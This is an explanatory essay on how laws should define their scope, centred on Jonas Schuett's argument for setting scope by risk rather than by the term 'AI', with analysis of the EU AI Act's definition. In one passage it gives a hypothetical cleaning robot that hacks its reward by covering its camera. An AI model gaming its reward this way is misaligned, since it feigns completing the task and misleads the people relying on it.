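# Over- and under-inclusive definitions of AI in law: Jonas Schuett's case for scope set by risk

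## Why does Schuett think laws should not be scoped by the term "AI"?

Jonas Schuett, a lawyer with a doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt, argues that lawmakers should not use a definition of artificial intelligence (AI) to set a law's scope, because no such definition picks out the systems that need rules. Lawmakers usually define "artificial intelligence" or "AI system" near the top of the text and apply the law's duties to whatever meets the definition. Schuett now goes by Jonas Freund, and the Institute for Law & AI lists his paper making this argument under that name (LawAI's *Jonas Freund*). He is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he leads the work on risk management (GovAI's *Jonas Freund*).

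Schuett first argued that laws should not define their scope by the term "AI" in *A Legal Definition of AI*, a preprint dated September 4, 2019. In August 2021 he rewrote it as *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which is still free to read online. The journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* published the article in 2023. His conclusion about the term has not changed since 2019, but the test he bases it on now has six requirements instead of five.

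Schuett divides a law's scope into four dimensions: what it applies to, to whom, where and when. He focuses on the first, which lawyers call the material scope. It can name an object, such as AI systems, or an activity, such as developing or using them. In his example, a law "applies to the development, deployment and use of AI systems", so its whole material scope depends on the legal definition of AI, the clause that fixes what the term means in that law. He sees problems with the term even before anyone drafts that clause, because people use "AI" for software that steers cars, plays video games and makes medical diagnoses, and these differ widely in the harm they can do. The term's meaning also changes over time, since people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works.

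### Over- and under-inclusive

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that the law should cover. Both are judged against the law's objective, not against what the term "really" means. For example, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, now before the US Congress, is meant to reduce the national security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced it in November 2025. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points out, a loose definition of "robot" could cover robot vacuums, while one that requires legs would exempt machines with similar vulnerabilities that move on wheels.

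A legal definition of AI could match computer scientists' usage exactly and still be badly over-inclusive, because computer scientists did not define their field by risk. Much of Schuett's argument follows from this point.

### The six requirements

In the 2021 text, Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition, including that it must not be over-inclusive and that it must not be under-inclusive. In 2019 he had treated these two as a single requirement.

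| A legal definition should be | What this means | Legal origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases that need no regulation, given the law's objective | Proportionality (Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union) |
| Not under-inclusive | It leaves no gap, given the law's objective | Effectiveness |
| Precise | Readers can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, ideally with a yes or no | Legal certainty in EU law; the vagueness doctrine in US law |
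| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty; the vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | Companies, authorities and courts can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It accommodates technical progress without constant amendment | Good legislative practice |

The treaty article provides that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". On this reasoning, a rule that burdens harmless systems exceeds that limit. For legal certainty, Schuett cites the 2009 *Heinrich* judgment, in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that people must be able to find out unequivocally what their rights and obligations are. For the vagueness doctrine, he cites *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), in which the US Supreme Court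 held that a statute denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

The two cases do not support Schuett equally. Security staff ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage, under a list of banned items that the EU had never published. His case is about secret law and supports Schuett only through the general principle. *Connally* concerned a duty to pay workers the "current rate" of wages in the locality, which is much closer to the problem of a vague definition. Schuett cites no case for practicability or flexibility (which he called "permanence" in 2019), and he describes them as good practice, not law.

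### The definitions and his verdicts

Schuett surveys definitions from both researchers and public bodies. John McCarthy, who coined the term in 1955, described AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard textbook, treat AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and select the action they expect to maximize some measure of performance. The US defense authorization act of 2018 gives several alternative definitions, including any artificial system that can learn from experience and any that performs tasks under unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans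 have set.

He then tests the collected definitions against the six requirements and finds that they fail the most important ones. They are over-inclusive because they cover game-playing agents, which achieve goals but which few people think need a regulator. In 2019, his example was the calculator. The definitions are also under-inclusive. A self-driving car that fails to see pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so a definition based on achieving goals would exclude a car that a road safety law should cover.

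The Turing test would be an even worse legal definition of AI. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange text messages with a human and a computer and try to tell which is which. A statute that defined AI as any computer that passes would exclude every self-driving car, since a car does not need to hold a conversation to drive. Courts also could not run the test each time someone disputed whether a system was AI. Schuett notes that even a completed test can leave the question open, as in 2014, when some people announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed but most AI researchers did not accept the claim.

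Schuett considers the definitions imprecise because they replace one difficult word with another. McCarthy explains "intelligence" in terms of "goals". Russell and Norvig's version depends on whether an action can be expected to maximize performance, which in many cases nobody can establish in advance. No system picks the best action every time, and it is unclear how often one would have to do so to count as intelligent. Lea (2015), in The Conversation's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, argues that law does need a definition and suggests that regulators look to how most AI scientists and engineers treat "intelligence". But Lea also quotes McCarthy's 2007 answer that there was no solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, which tends to support Schuett's argument.

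Schuett is less critical of the definitions on the other requirements. In 2019 he said it was debatable whether they are understandable and practicable, apart from the Turing test. He accepts that they are flexible enough. In 2021 he concluded that definitions of AI are "inherently over-inclusive and vague", and he doubts that any definition could meet all six requirements.

### How well the verdicts hold up

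That overall judgment rightly leaves out under-inclusiveness, which is the weakest of Schuett's criticisms. His examples depend on the Turing test and on definitions that require success, and few laws use either. The OECD's definition doesn't require success, so a car that overlooks pedestrians is still an AI system under it, because the car still makes decisions that influence its surroundings. Even under McCarthy's definition, a court could reasonably read "ability to achieve goals" as describing the system's purpose, not setting a minimum standard of performance.

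A deeper problem with rating the collection as a single item is that Schuett gives no legal objective to judge it against, though by his own account nobody can say whether a definition is over-inclusive without one. Most of the definitions he surveys were never meant to carry regulatory duties. McCarthy, Russell and Norvig were describing a field of research. The 2018 defense act used its definition to organise AI development inside the US Department of Defense, where including a game-playing agent does no harm and might be the intention. The "no" for over-inclusiveness is therefore better read as a prediction, since it cannot be a finding about these texts as they stand. The prediction is that if a lawmaker used one of them to impose safety or liability duties, those duties would apply to many systems that do not need them. It rests on the general argument that "AI" covers systems with very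 different risks, so the term will rarely match whatever a given law is meant to prevent. This seems right to me for most laws that impose duties, though it would not apply to a law that only asked government departments to list their AI projects.

Schuett seems too generous in judging that definitions of AI are flexible enough for law. *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI*, a Stanford Law School notice of an article by the law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, quotes their view that the next technical advance would probably make a perfect definition of today's AI useless, and that a definition from a decade earlier would have missed neural networks. Schuett's evidence in 2019 was that the Turing test had lasted almost 70 years, but it lasted because it mentions no technology, and a statute could not use it anyway. The OECD's definition, which legislators have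 borrowed, needed an update after four years.

Official texts support Schuett's main complaint better than his own survey does. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) analysed one hundred definitions from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements, across 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third do not define AI at all. Weitzel describes most of the definitions as inapplicable, vague or over-inclusive, which is close to Schuett's own summary. However, over-inclusion matters less in national strategies, because they impose no duties. Weitzel also draws a different lesson, proposing a definition of AI and a framework for deciding when a definition should err towards covering too much or too little, since one definition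 is unlikely to serve every domain.

### Can courts not sort it out?

Schuett responds to an objection from Matthew Scherer's 2016 article on regulating AI systems, that many laws use imprecise words and courts manage to apply them. He replies that vagueness is a matter of degree. Lawmakers may have to accept some of it, but "AI" is near the vaguest end of the range. He also argues that leaving the term to judges would not avoid the problem, because their case-by-case rulings would have to meet the same six requirements.

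The reply about degree is plausible but unsupported. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day, and Schuett would need to show that "AI" is harder to apply. It may well be, because courts have centuries of decisions on "reasonable care" and hardly any on "AI", but that difference would shrink as rulings accumulate.

Leaving scope to the courts moves the problem of definition, but it matters who solves it. A judge can look at one actual system and one actual harm, and can avoid absurd results that a drafter would not foresee. Partly for this reason, Casey and Lemley (2019), in *You Might Be a Robot*, want the law to regulate behaviour rather than things ("verbs, not nouns") wherever possible. Where the law must tell robots from other entities, they would decide case by case using six functional criteria, which they think courts are generally better placed than legislators to apply. If definitions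 are necessary, they want regulators to write short-lived ones. Schuett does not contest the claim about courts. He attributes the difference to legal tradition, because civil law scholars like himself prefer definitions in statutes.

Schuett concedes more than he has to. A company that must decide before launch whether to document, test or register a product gets little help from a ruling that may come years later. For such duties, case-by-case judgment makes the law fit better but reduces legal certainty, which is one of Schuett's requirements. Casey and Lemley have the stronger argument on liability after an accident, where a court has to look at the facts anyway. The two sides are close on the main point, since neither wants a statute's scope to depend on the term "AI". Schuett wants lawmakers to start with the risk and define the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that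 cause it.

### Scoring definitions against "AI"

In *How VADER is your AI?*, computer scientists Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) try to measure how good official definitions of AI are by testing them against six premises. A definition should be neutral between technologies, use unambiguous technical terms, avoid subjective terms such as "cognition", exclude work from outside information and communication technology (ICT), exclude ICT that is not AI, and include all AI techniques.

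For the last three premises, they compiled a set of examples. Eight come from outside ICT, including the thermostat, the steam engine governor and linear regression. Twenty are ordinary ICT, such as compilers, operating systems and dashboards. Thirteen are techniques they regard as sufficient to make a system AI, including evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and language models. A definition that includes examples from either non-AI group, or favours some technologies over others, gets the worst score, "critical risk". Breaches of the other premises lead to "revision needed".

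None of the six definitions that Bezerra and colleagues assessed in their revised version of January 2025 passed. They rated five a critical risk: the OECD's of 2019 and 2023, the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act's, a British bill's and a Brazilian one's. The final EU AI Act's definition did best, with a rating of "revision needed". The OECD's 2019 definition was broad enough to cover a thermostat, yet it missed generative AI because it did not mention "content" among a system's outputs. The first version, of February 2024, used seven premises and seven definitions, and none of those definitions passed either. The ranking is coarse because the scores rest on the researchers' own reading of each text and a single breach is enough for the worst mark.

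Bezerra and colleagues test whether a definition fits AI, whereas Schuett asks whether it fits the need for regulation, so their study does not confirm his argument. Both standards exclude thermostats, which are neither AI nor a plausible target for an AI law. The standards differ on reinforcement learning. A definition must include it to pass VADER, but the game-playing agents that Schuett gives as a case of over-inclusion often use it. They also differ on logistic regression, which VADER lists for exclusion as plain statistics, although a bank can use it to turn down loan applicants. A law against discriminatory lending that left it out would score better on VADER but would be under-inclusive by its own objective.

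## What does he propose instead, and does it pass his own test?

In his 2019 preprint, Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from a specific risk instead of a definition of AI. They would first choose the risk they want to reduce, then find the property of the system that is responsible for it, and then define that property precisely. The law would apply to anything with that property and would not need to mention "AI". A legislature worried about driverless cars hitting pedestrians would define self-driving cars, and it could ignore whether their software counts as intelligent.

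Finding the responsible property is the hard part. Lawmakers can choose a risk by vote and leave the wording to a drafter, but they need evidence to say which property causes the harm, and several may contribute.

### Technical approaches, applications and capabilities

Schuett sorts the candidates into three kinds: technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). In 2019 he called technical approaches "designs" and applications "use cases".

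His example of a technical approach is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A law could define it as the machine learning task of using reward signals to learn a rule for choosing actions. He ties it to two risks, side effects and reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt might cause a side effect by knocking over a vase on its way to a stain, because the reward takes no account of vases. It might also hack the reward by covering its camera, which earns the reward without any cleaning.

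Facial recognition is his example of an application. A law could define it as the automatic processing of images of faces to identify people, verify who they are or sort them into categories. The risks are bias, since a system may make more mistakes with some groups than others, and loss of privacy, since it lets someone track people without their consent.

One capability he uses is automated decision-making, which he connects with a loss of human control. A law could define it as making decisions by technical means without human involvement. Another capability is physical interaction with the environment. A law cannot set its scope by capability alone, because it also needs a noun such as "software" or "systems" to identify what has the capability.

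Some of these properties are more closely tied to their risks than others. Tracking people is one of the purposes of facial recognition, so a law that names facial recognition comes close to targeting the source of the privacy harm. Reinforcement learning is less closely tied to its risk, because reward hacking hurts nobody in a video game but matters a great deal in a machine that moves around a hospital.

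### The ratings

Schuett rates the three kinds of property against the same six requirements he applied to definitions of AI, answering "yes", "no", "debatable" or "unknown" for each. In the table, only a "yes" counts as a pass.

| Scope set by | Passes on over-inclusiveness? | Passes on under-inclusiveness? | Passes on the other four requirements | Total out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI | No | No | 1 | 1 |
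| Technical approaches | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| Applications | Yes | No | 3 | 4 |
| Capabilities | No | No | 4 | 4 |

Most of the gain is in precision, understandability and practicability. It is easier to tell whether a system recognises faces than whether it is intelligent, which helps a company that has to know its duties before launch. But the argument against "AI" began with the objection that its scope fits the risk badly. On that problem, only the over-inclusiveness rating for applications improves, and no rating improves for under-inclusiveness.

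Even the "yes" for applications depends on how narrowly the drafter defines them. A law against police surveillance that applied to "facial recognition" without qualification would also cover every phone that unlocks with it, so the law would be over-inclusive relative to its own objective.

Capabilities do best on the four remaining requirements, including flexibility. According to the 2019 preprint, designs and use cases are both likely to change, so a law that names them will need updating. Schuett suggests a broad definition in the statute and a more specific one in administrative rules, which officials can amend without going through the legislature.

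None of the three kinds of properties passes his test by itself. He says a definition "must" meet four of the six requirements, including avoiding under-inclusiveness. His properties do better than "AI" in his comparison, but not well enough to pass. The ratings are too coarse even for that comparison. He concedes that they are subjective and give a false impression that the requirements are binary, but defends them because courts must eventually decide yes or no. That is true of a court applying a finished law, but a lawmaker choosing between two drafts needs to know which one misses fewer dangerous systems, and a row of four "no" ratings doesn't show that.

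### Combining properties

Schuett addresses over-inclusiveness with the multi-element definition, a scope clause that requires several properties at once. In his 2021 example, a law would apply to facial recognition that the police use and that relies on supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. In 2019 he recommended two to four elements, because longer lists quickly become impracticable. He would allow a single element only for a law about one specific use, such as self-driving cars. Lawmakers can also nest the elements. In another of his examples, the whole law covers software for medical diagnosis, one chapter covers only systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, and a single provision covers systems that can perform surgery.

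Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of systems that the law covers. It may remove systems that need no rules, but it may also remove dangerous ones, and it can't bring in dangerous systems that the clause had missed. Adding an alternative with "or" can only expand the set, so it may bring in those missed systems but can't remove harmless ones.

These invented figures illustrate the size of the trade-off. Suppose that, given a law's objective, 100 out of 1,000 systems need rules. The percentages of systems caught needlessly are out of all systems caught, and the percentages of systems missed are out of the 100 that need rules.

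| Scope clause (invented figures) | Caught | Of those, need rules | Caught needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 600 | 80 | 520 (87%) | 20 (20%) |
| One application | 120 | 85 | 35 (29%) | 15 (15%) |
| That application *and* a technique | 90 | 75 | 15 (17%) | 25 (25%) |
| That application *or* another one | 180 | 95 | 85 (47%) | 5 (5%) |

Replacing "AI" with an application brings the big improvement, and here it reduces both kinds of error. Adding the technique spares 20 harmless systems but also exempts 10 dangerous ones. On these figures, the narrower clause is better only if missing a dangerous system is less than twice as bad as burdening a harmless one. Adding the second application is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as bad. Schuett's advice to use several elements in most cases therefore relies on a judgment about how bad each error is, which he doesn't argue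 for.

In his own example, the bias and the loss of privacy come from the police recognising faces, whatever technique the software uses. If the supplier switched from supervised learning to another method, the system would fall outside the law even though the police used it in the same way. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and impact, and use technical proxies sparingly. That seems right for police facial recognition, and the clause would be better without its reference to supervised learning. A technique belongs in a scope clause when it contributes to the harm, as reinforcement learning does to reward hacking.

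### Does every rule fail this test?

An older objection from legal theory threatens the test itself. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, treats rules as generalisations that officials follow even where they fit badly. He summarises the account in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), with the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not, so the rule is both over- and under-inclusive, and lawmakers know this when they adopt it. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fit badly in a situation nobody could have imagined when it was written.

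Schauer regards over- and under-inclusive rules as "not defective," DeCew reports in a review of his book. Counter-examples raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. If people may depart from a rule whenever it fits badly, they are applying the purpose behind it and using the rule only as a rule of thumb.

If that is correct, Schuett's "must not" cannot be literal. No statute would satisfy it, including one written by his own procedure, so failing it is no special argument against the term "AI". Reading it as "as little as possible" does not quite work either, because a lawmaker would minimise over-inclusion by covering nothing and under-inclusion by covering everything, and cannot do both. A more workable reading is that if another wording would reduce one error without adding to the other, the lawmaker should use it. This keeps the connection with proportionality, since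 a burden that a better draft would have avoided is hard to call necessary. Where two drafts trade one error for the other, the requirement leaves the choice to the lawmaker.

Schuett has since moved towards this position himself. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) discuss laws for the most capable general-purpose systems and say that it is often difficult to distinguish systems that pose significant risks from those that do not. More cautious regimes may therefore include more systems, and more permissive ones fewer. This trades over-inclusion against under-inclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition on both.

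In most cases, a scope set by risk is still better than one set by the term "AI". Schauer notes that larger categories are more likely to be over- and under-inclusive than smaller ones, and "AI" is a very large category. In the invented example, the application clause produces fewer errors of both kinds than "AI", so it is better however a lawmaker weighs them. But if a broad definition of AI caught 600 systems, including 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, a lawmaker who feared missing a single dangerous system more than burdening hundreds of harmless ones could reasonably prefer it.

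Narrow clauses also have a drawback that the ratings don't reflect. A single narrow clause leaves everything else in one large unregulated category, which may still include dangerous systems. To get the benefit of small categories, a legislature has to write many narrow clauses and keep adding more.

Schauer also makes a tentative case for breadth. If a restaurant has a rule against dogs, letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs. Officials with the power to make exceptions may likewise find it easier to excuse a harmless system from an AI law than to extend the law to a dangerous system that its text omits. Over-inclusion would then be the easier mistake to correct. Even so, a company may spend money on compliance before anyone excuses it, and one that cannot afford to ask may never be excused.

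### Is risk a sound basis for scope?

Schuett assumes that lawmakers can identify the risk and say which systems carry it. Kaminski (2023), a law professor at the University of Colorado, doubts in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk is a neutral starting point. She argues that risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from fields such as environmental law. It works best on harms that regulators can measure, and it can lead them to overlook the others. Setting an acceptable level for a toxic chemical is easier than telling a developer to make a system fair, because people disagree about what fairness is. Some want the law to treat everyone the same, while others think equal treatment can leave existing disadvantages in place.

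She also argues that risk regulation can present policy choices as technical findings. When regulators used animal studies to estimate how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they converted the results using a factor of one hundred. The number looked scientific, but choosing it was a policy decision. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adds that some risks of AI cannot be calculated at all, and that calling an outcome undesirable is already a value judgment.

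Some of Kaminski's criticism concerns what a law requires rather than what it covers. She objects that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes nobody should, and that it often fails to compensate those it does not protect. Schuett's procedure is compatible with a ban on whatever falls within the scope, and with a right to damages. Her point that some harms are hard to quantify affects him more directly, because she includes two of his own examples, bias and privacy, among them. A legislature that started only from risks it could quantify would leave out bias and privacy, and that choice of risks would make the law under-inclusive even before its definition was drafted.

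However, choosing a risk does not require a number. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that lawmakers can rank harms to fundamental rights by severity even where they cannot quantify them. Courts already make similar judgements when they decide that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case. Gasiola and colleagues favour considering severity before probability. The usual formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results, so a terrible but very unlikely harm can come out as a minor risk. Ranking answers the objection about measurement but not Kaminski's point about hidden policy choices, since somebody still has to decide where on the ranking the law should begin. Schuett's test involves the same choice, because calling a system "not in need of regulation"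 means judging its risk acceptable.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems choose whichever method gives a low result. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm in any conversation. A company could report the risk per conversation, which looks tiny, even though at least one harm is almost certain over a million conversations. It could also collect little data, observe no harm, and put the probability at zero.

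Schuett's proposal is less exposed to this problem than a law that applied to "high-risk systems" and left companies to work out which systems those are. Under his procedure, the legislature judges the risk once, and a company then has to answer a factual question, such as whether the police use its product to recognise faces. The drawback is rigidity. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats an argument that classifying systems by intended use can make rules too strict or too lenient, because the classification can't adjust as circumstances change. It favours assessing scenarios in which several risk factors interact. That would probably fit individual cases better, but if such an assessment decided whether the law applied, companies would again be judging their own risk, and they would know less in advance about their duties. It makes more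 sense to use a defined property to decide who is covered, and then use the scenarios to decide how demanding the requirements for each system should be.

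## Does the EU AI Act set its scope by the term AI or by risk?

The EU AI Act sets its scope by both the term AI and risk. Software must meet the Act's definition of an "AI system", and most duties apply only if lawmakers consider its intended use risky. When Schuett read the first draft in 2021, he thought the definition hardly mattered. It matters more in the final Act, because it can exempt software put to the uses the Act is meant to control.

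### Schuett's reading of the 2021 proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique from a list, Annex I, and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. A separate list, Annex III, named the high-risk uses.

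Schuett called the term AI an "empty shell" in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The Commission had presumably kept the term for communication purposes. In his view, the scope was set by combining the techniques in Annex I with the uses in Annex III, which is close to the multi-element definition he recommends.

Schuett suggested three improvements. The Commission could state openly, for example in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles), that the scope did not depend on the term AI. This might stop people from believing the Act would regulate every use of Bayesian statistics. The Commission could also distinguish between techniques, because he thought recruiting software that used simple statistics would be less risky than recruiting software that used supervised learning. Finally, it could add capabilities to the scope clause to make the scope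 narrower and more precise.

The recruiting example doesn't work well because logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is also a form of supervised learning. It learns from records of past applicants labelled "hired" or "rejected", finding a weight for each fact about them. It then adds up the weighted facts about a new applicant and converts the total into a probability of being hired. If past managers preferred men, the model can reproduce that preference, as a neural network can. A law that treated "simple statistics" and "supervised learning" differently would have to specify which category logistic regression belongs to.

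Other critics thought the definition was far too broad. Barczentewicz (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, warned that it would regulate a wide range of software at considerable cost. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, pointed out that any program that computes a mean would count as AI, because it uses a statistical procedure. If Schuett's reading is right, this overstates the burden, since few duties would apply to such a program unless someone intended it for a listed use. But it shows that the technique list excluded almost nothing, so the limits on the Act's duties came almost entirely from the list of uses.

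Glauner saw no need for a general AI law, but his proposal resembles Schuett's. He wanted lawmakers to define prohibited and high-risk uses without mentioning AI, partly because people might carry out the same practices using non-AI methods.

### The definition lawmakers adopted

EU lawmakers dropped the list of AI techniques but kept the term "AI". *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces the changes. In November 2022, the Council, which represents national governments, deleted the list in Annex I and wrote machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself. The recitals in the Council's version still named logistic regression as a covered technique. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a definition that named no techniques, modelled on the OECD's.

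The definition in Article 3(1) of the final Act covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Element of Article 3(1) | What it excludes, on the Commission's reading |
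|---|---|
| Machine-based | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| Designed for varying levels of autonomy | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| May adapt after deployment | Nothing, because this element is optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | No exclusion given |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Simpler traditional software, and rules that only humans defined |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little, since ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations |
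| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Passive systems |

Whether a system counts as AI under the Act therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Recital 12 links inference to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so a shorter list of techniques remains in the recital.

Schuett wrote before this wording existed, so applying his requirements to it extends his argument. The term now limits the Act's scope, because "infers" excludes some software that the 2021 list would have included. But it is less precise than a list, and Schuett wanted a definition that ideally gives a clear yes or no. The Commission accepts that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside the definition, and advises against applying it mechanically.

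### From definition to duties

A system that meets the AI Act's definition of AI faces the Act's main rules only if it also falls under a prohibition (Article 5), the high-risk rules (Article 6) or the transparency duties (Article 50), such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission says in its guidelines on the definition (paragraph 63) that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

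A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU product laws. (The final Act lists those laws in an annex that is also called Annex I.) Or it can be intended for one of the uses in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

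This structure addresses most of Schuett's complaint about over-inclusiveness. A game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning is an AI system under Article 3(1), but the high-risk rules normally don't apply to it.

The one notable exception was Article 4, which required everyone who provides or deploys any AI system to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, so its scope depended only on the definition of AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. According to the recitals, a strict obligation did not suit all providers and deployers and was a particular burden for smaller firms. Schuett would have predicted this for a duty that applied to all AI.

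The EU AI Act's definition of AI does more harm by excluding too much than by including too much. Annex III already leaves out the uses that lawmakers consider harmless, so also requiring a system to be "AI" can only exempt software intended for a risky purpose.

### Three ways to decide on benefits

Suppose a public agency uses software to decide who is eligible for housing support. Annex III lists this use in point 5(a), which, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. The agency could build the software in several ways.

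A neural network trained on past decisions is clearly AI, because the Commission's guidelines include deep learning. The system would be high-risk, even if a caseworker approved each decision. The Act's exemption for systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, as this one probably would.

Logistic regression is harder to classify. In paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It says these systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that long-established use may be a sign that a system does not. Paragraph 49 also excludes systems whose performance can be achieved with a "basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning.

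The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression is nevertheless covered when an agency uses it to decide on benefits. On this reading, paragraph 42 concerns regression only in the context of mathematical optimisation. Paragraph 45 separates improvements in a system's computational performance from adjustments to its "decision making models", and a model that learns how to judge claimants falls under the second. The ICCL also objects that how long people have used a method is irrelevant. It was responding to the first version of the guidelines, from February 2025, but the July version keeps the wording it criticised.

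The ICCL's reading is better. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled data and applying it to new cases, which is how the agency's regression would work. The examples under paragraph 49 are much cruder than that regression, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Still, an agency that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules could cite paragraphs 42 and 49. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

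The definition gives its strangest result for hand-written rules. If programmers write "approve if income is below €1,200 a month and the applicant has two children", the software follows rules that only humans defined, and under recital 12 the definition should not cover it. But in paragraph 39 of its guidelines, the Commission counts expert systems as AI when they draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded. An agency could put the same eligibility rules into an expert system, get the same decisions and fall under the Act. The guidelines are also inconsistent about medical expert systems. Paragraph 39 gives early ones for diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, while paragraph 55 refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems".

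| How the software decides | AI under Article 3(1)? | High-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression trained on past decisions | Probably, but the guidelines are unclear | Probably |
| Fixed rules written by programmers | No | No |
| The same rules in an expert system | Probably | Probably |

A claimant who wrongly loses housing support is equally harmed in all four cases. Simple software can do great damage, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then used the results to demand repayment of benefits. Many people with irregular earnings were billed for debts they did not owe. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Annex III covers reclaiming benefits as well as granting them, but software that averages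 incomes and applies fixed rules would very probably not count as AI under the Act.

### Should the technique matter at all?

The case for a narrow definition is reasonable. Trincado Castán reports that its supporters think machine learning brings problems that ordinary software does not, such as opacity and unforeseeable behaviour. Some would have excluded even expert systems on these grounds. A wide definition also imposes compliance costs. Estimates range from about €5,000 to €400,000, though their accuracy is disputed.

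Fixed rules and neural networks do differ in opacity. A lawyer can read a fixed income rule and show that it contradicts the statute, which is much harder with a neural network. But the Act's high-risk rules are also meant to protect people from inaccurate and discriminatory decisions, and a readable rule can produce those on a large scale. Where a duty only makes sense for one technique, the Act can limit that duty without narrowing its scope. Article 10 already does this by applying its quality criteria to the training data of systems that are trained, but only to the test data of systems built without training.

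Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued for a simple, broad definition in a *Wired* essay in March 2022. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she opposed limiting AI to "complex" machine learning because this could leave systems without oversight. The summary adds that she did not want the definition to be too broad either, since that might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system". Trincado Castán reports a similar worry, that narrow definitions reward developers for switching to a technique the law does not list.

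Both worries arise because agencies have a reason to choose an exempt way of deciding on benefits, even if it makes worse decisions, when the law regulates some ways and exempts others. Changing which techniques are exempt changes which software agencies will choose, but the incentive disappears only if the law covers the use regardless of technique. Glauner reached that conclusion because he thought the definition was too broad, and it also follows from Bryson's concern about oversight. Schuett's procedure also allows the law to cover a use regardless of technique, though his suggestion to distinguish between techniques supports the opposite approach.

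Bryson has since defended the Act as a whole, calling it a "rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025).

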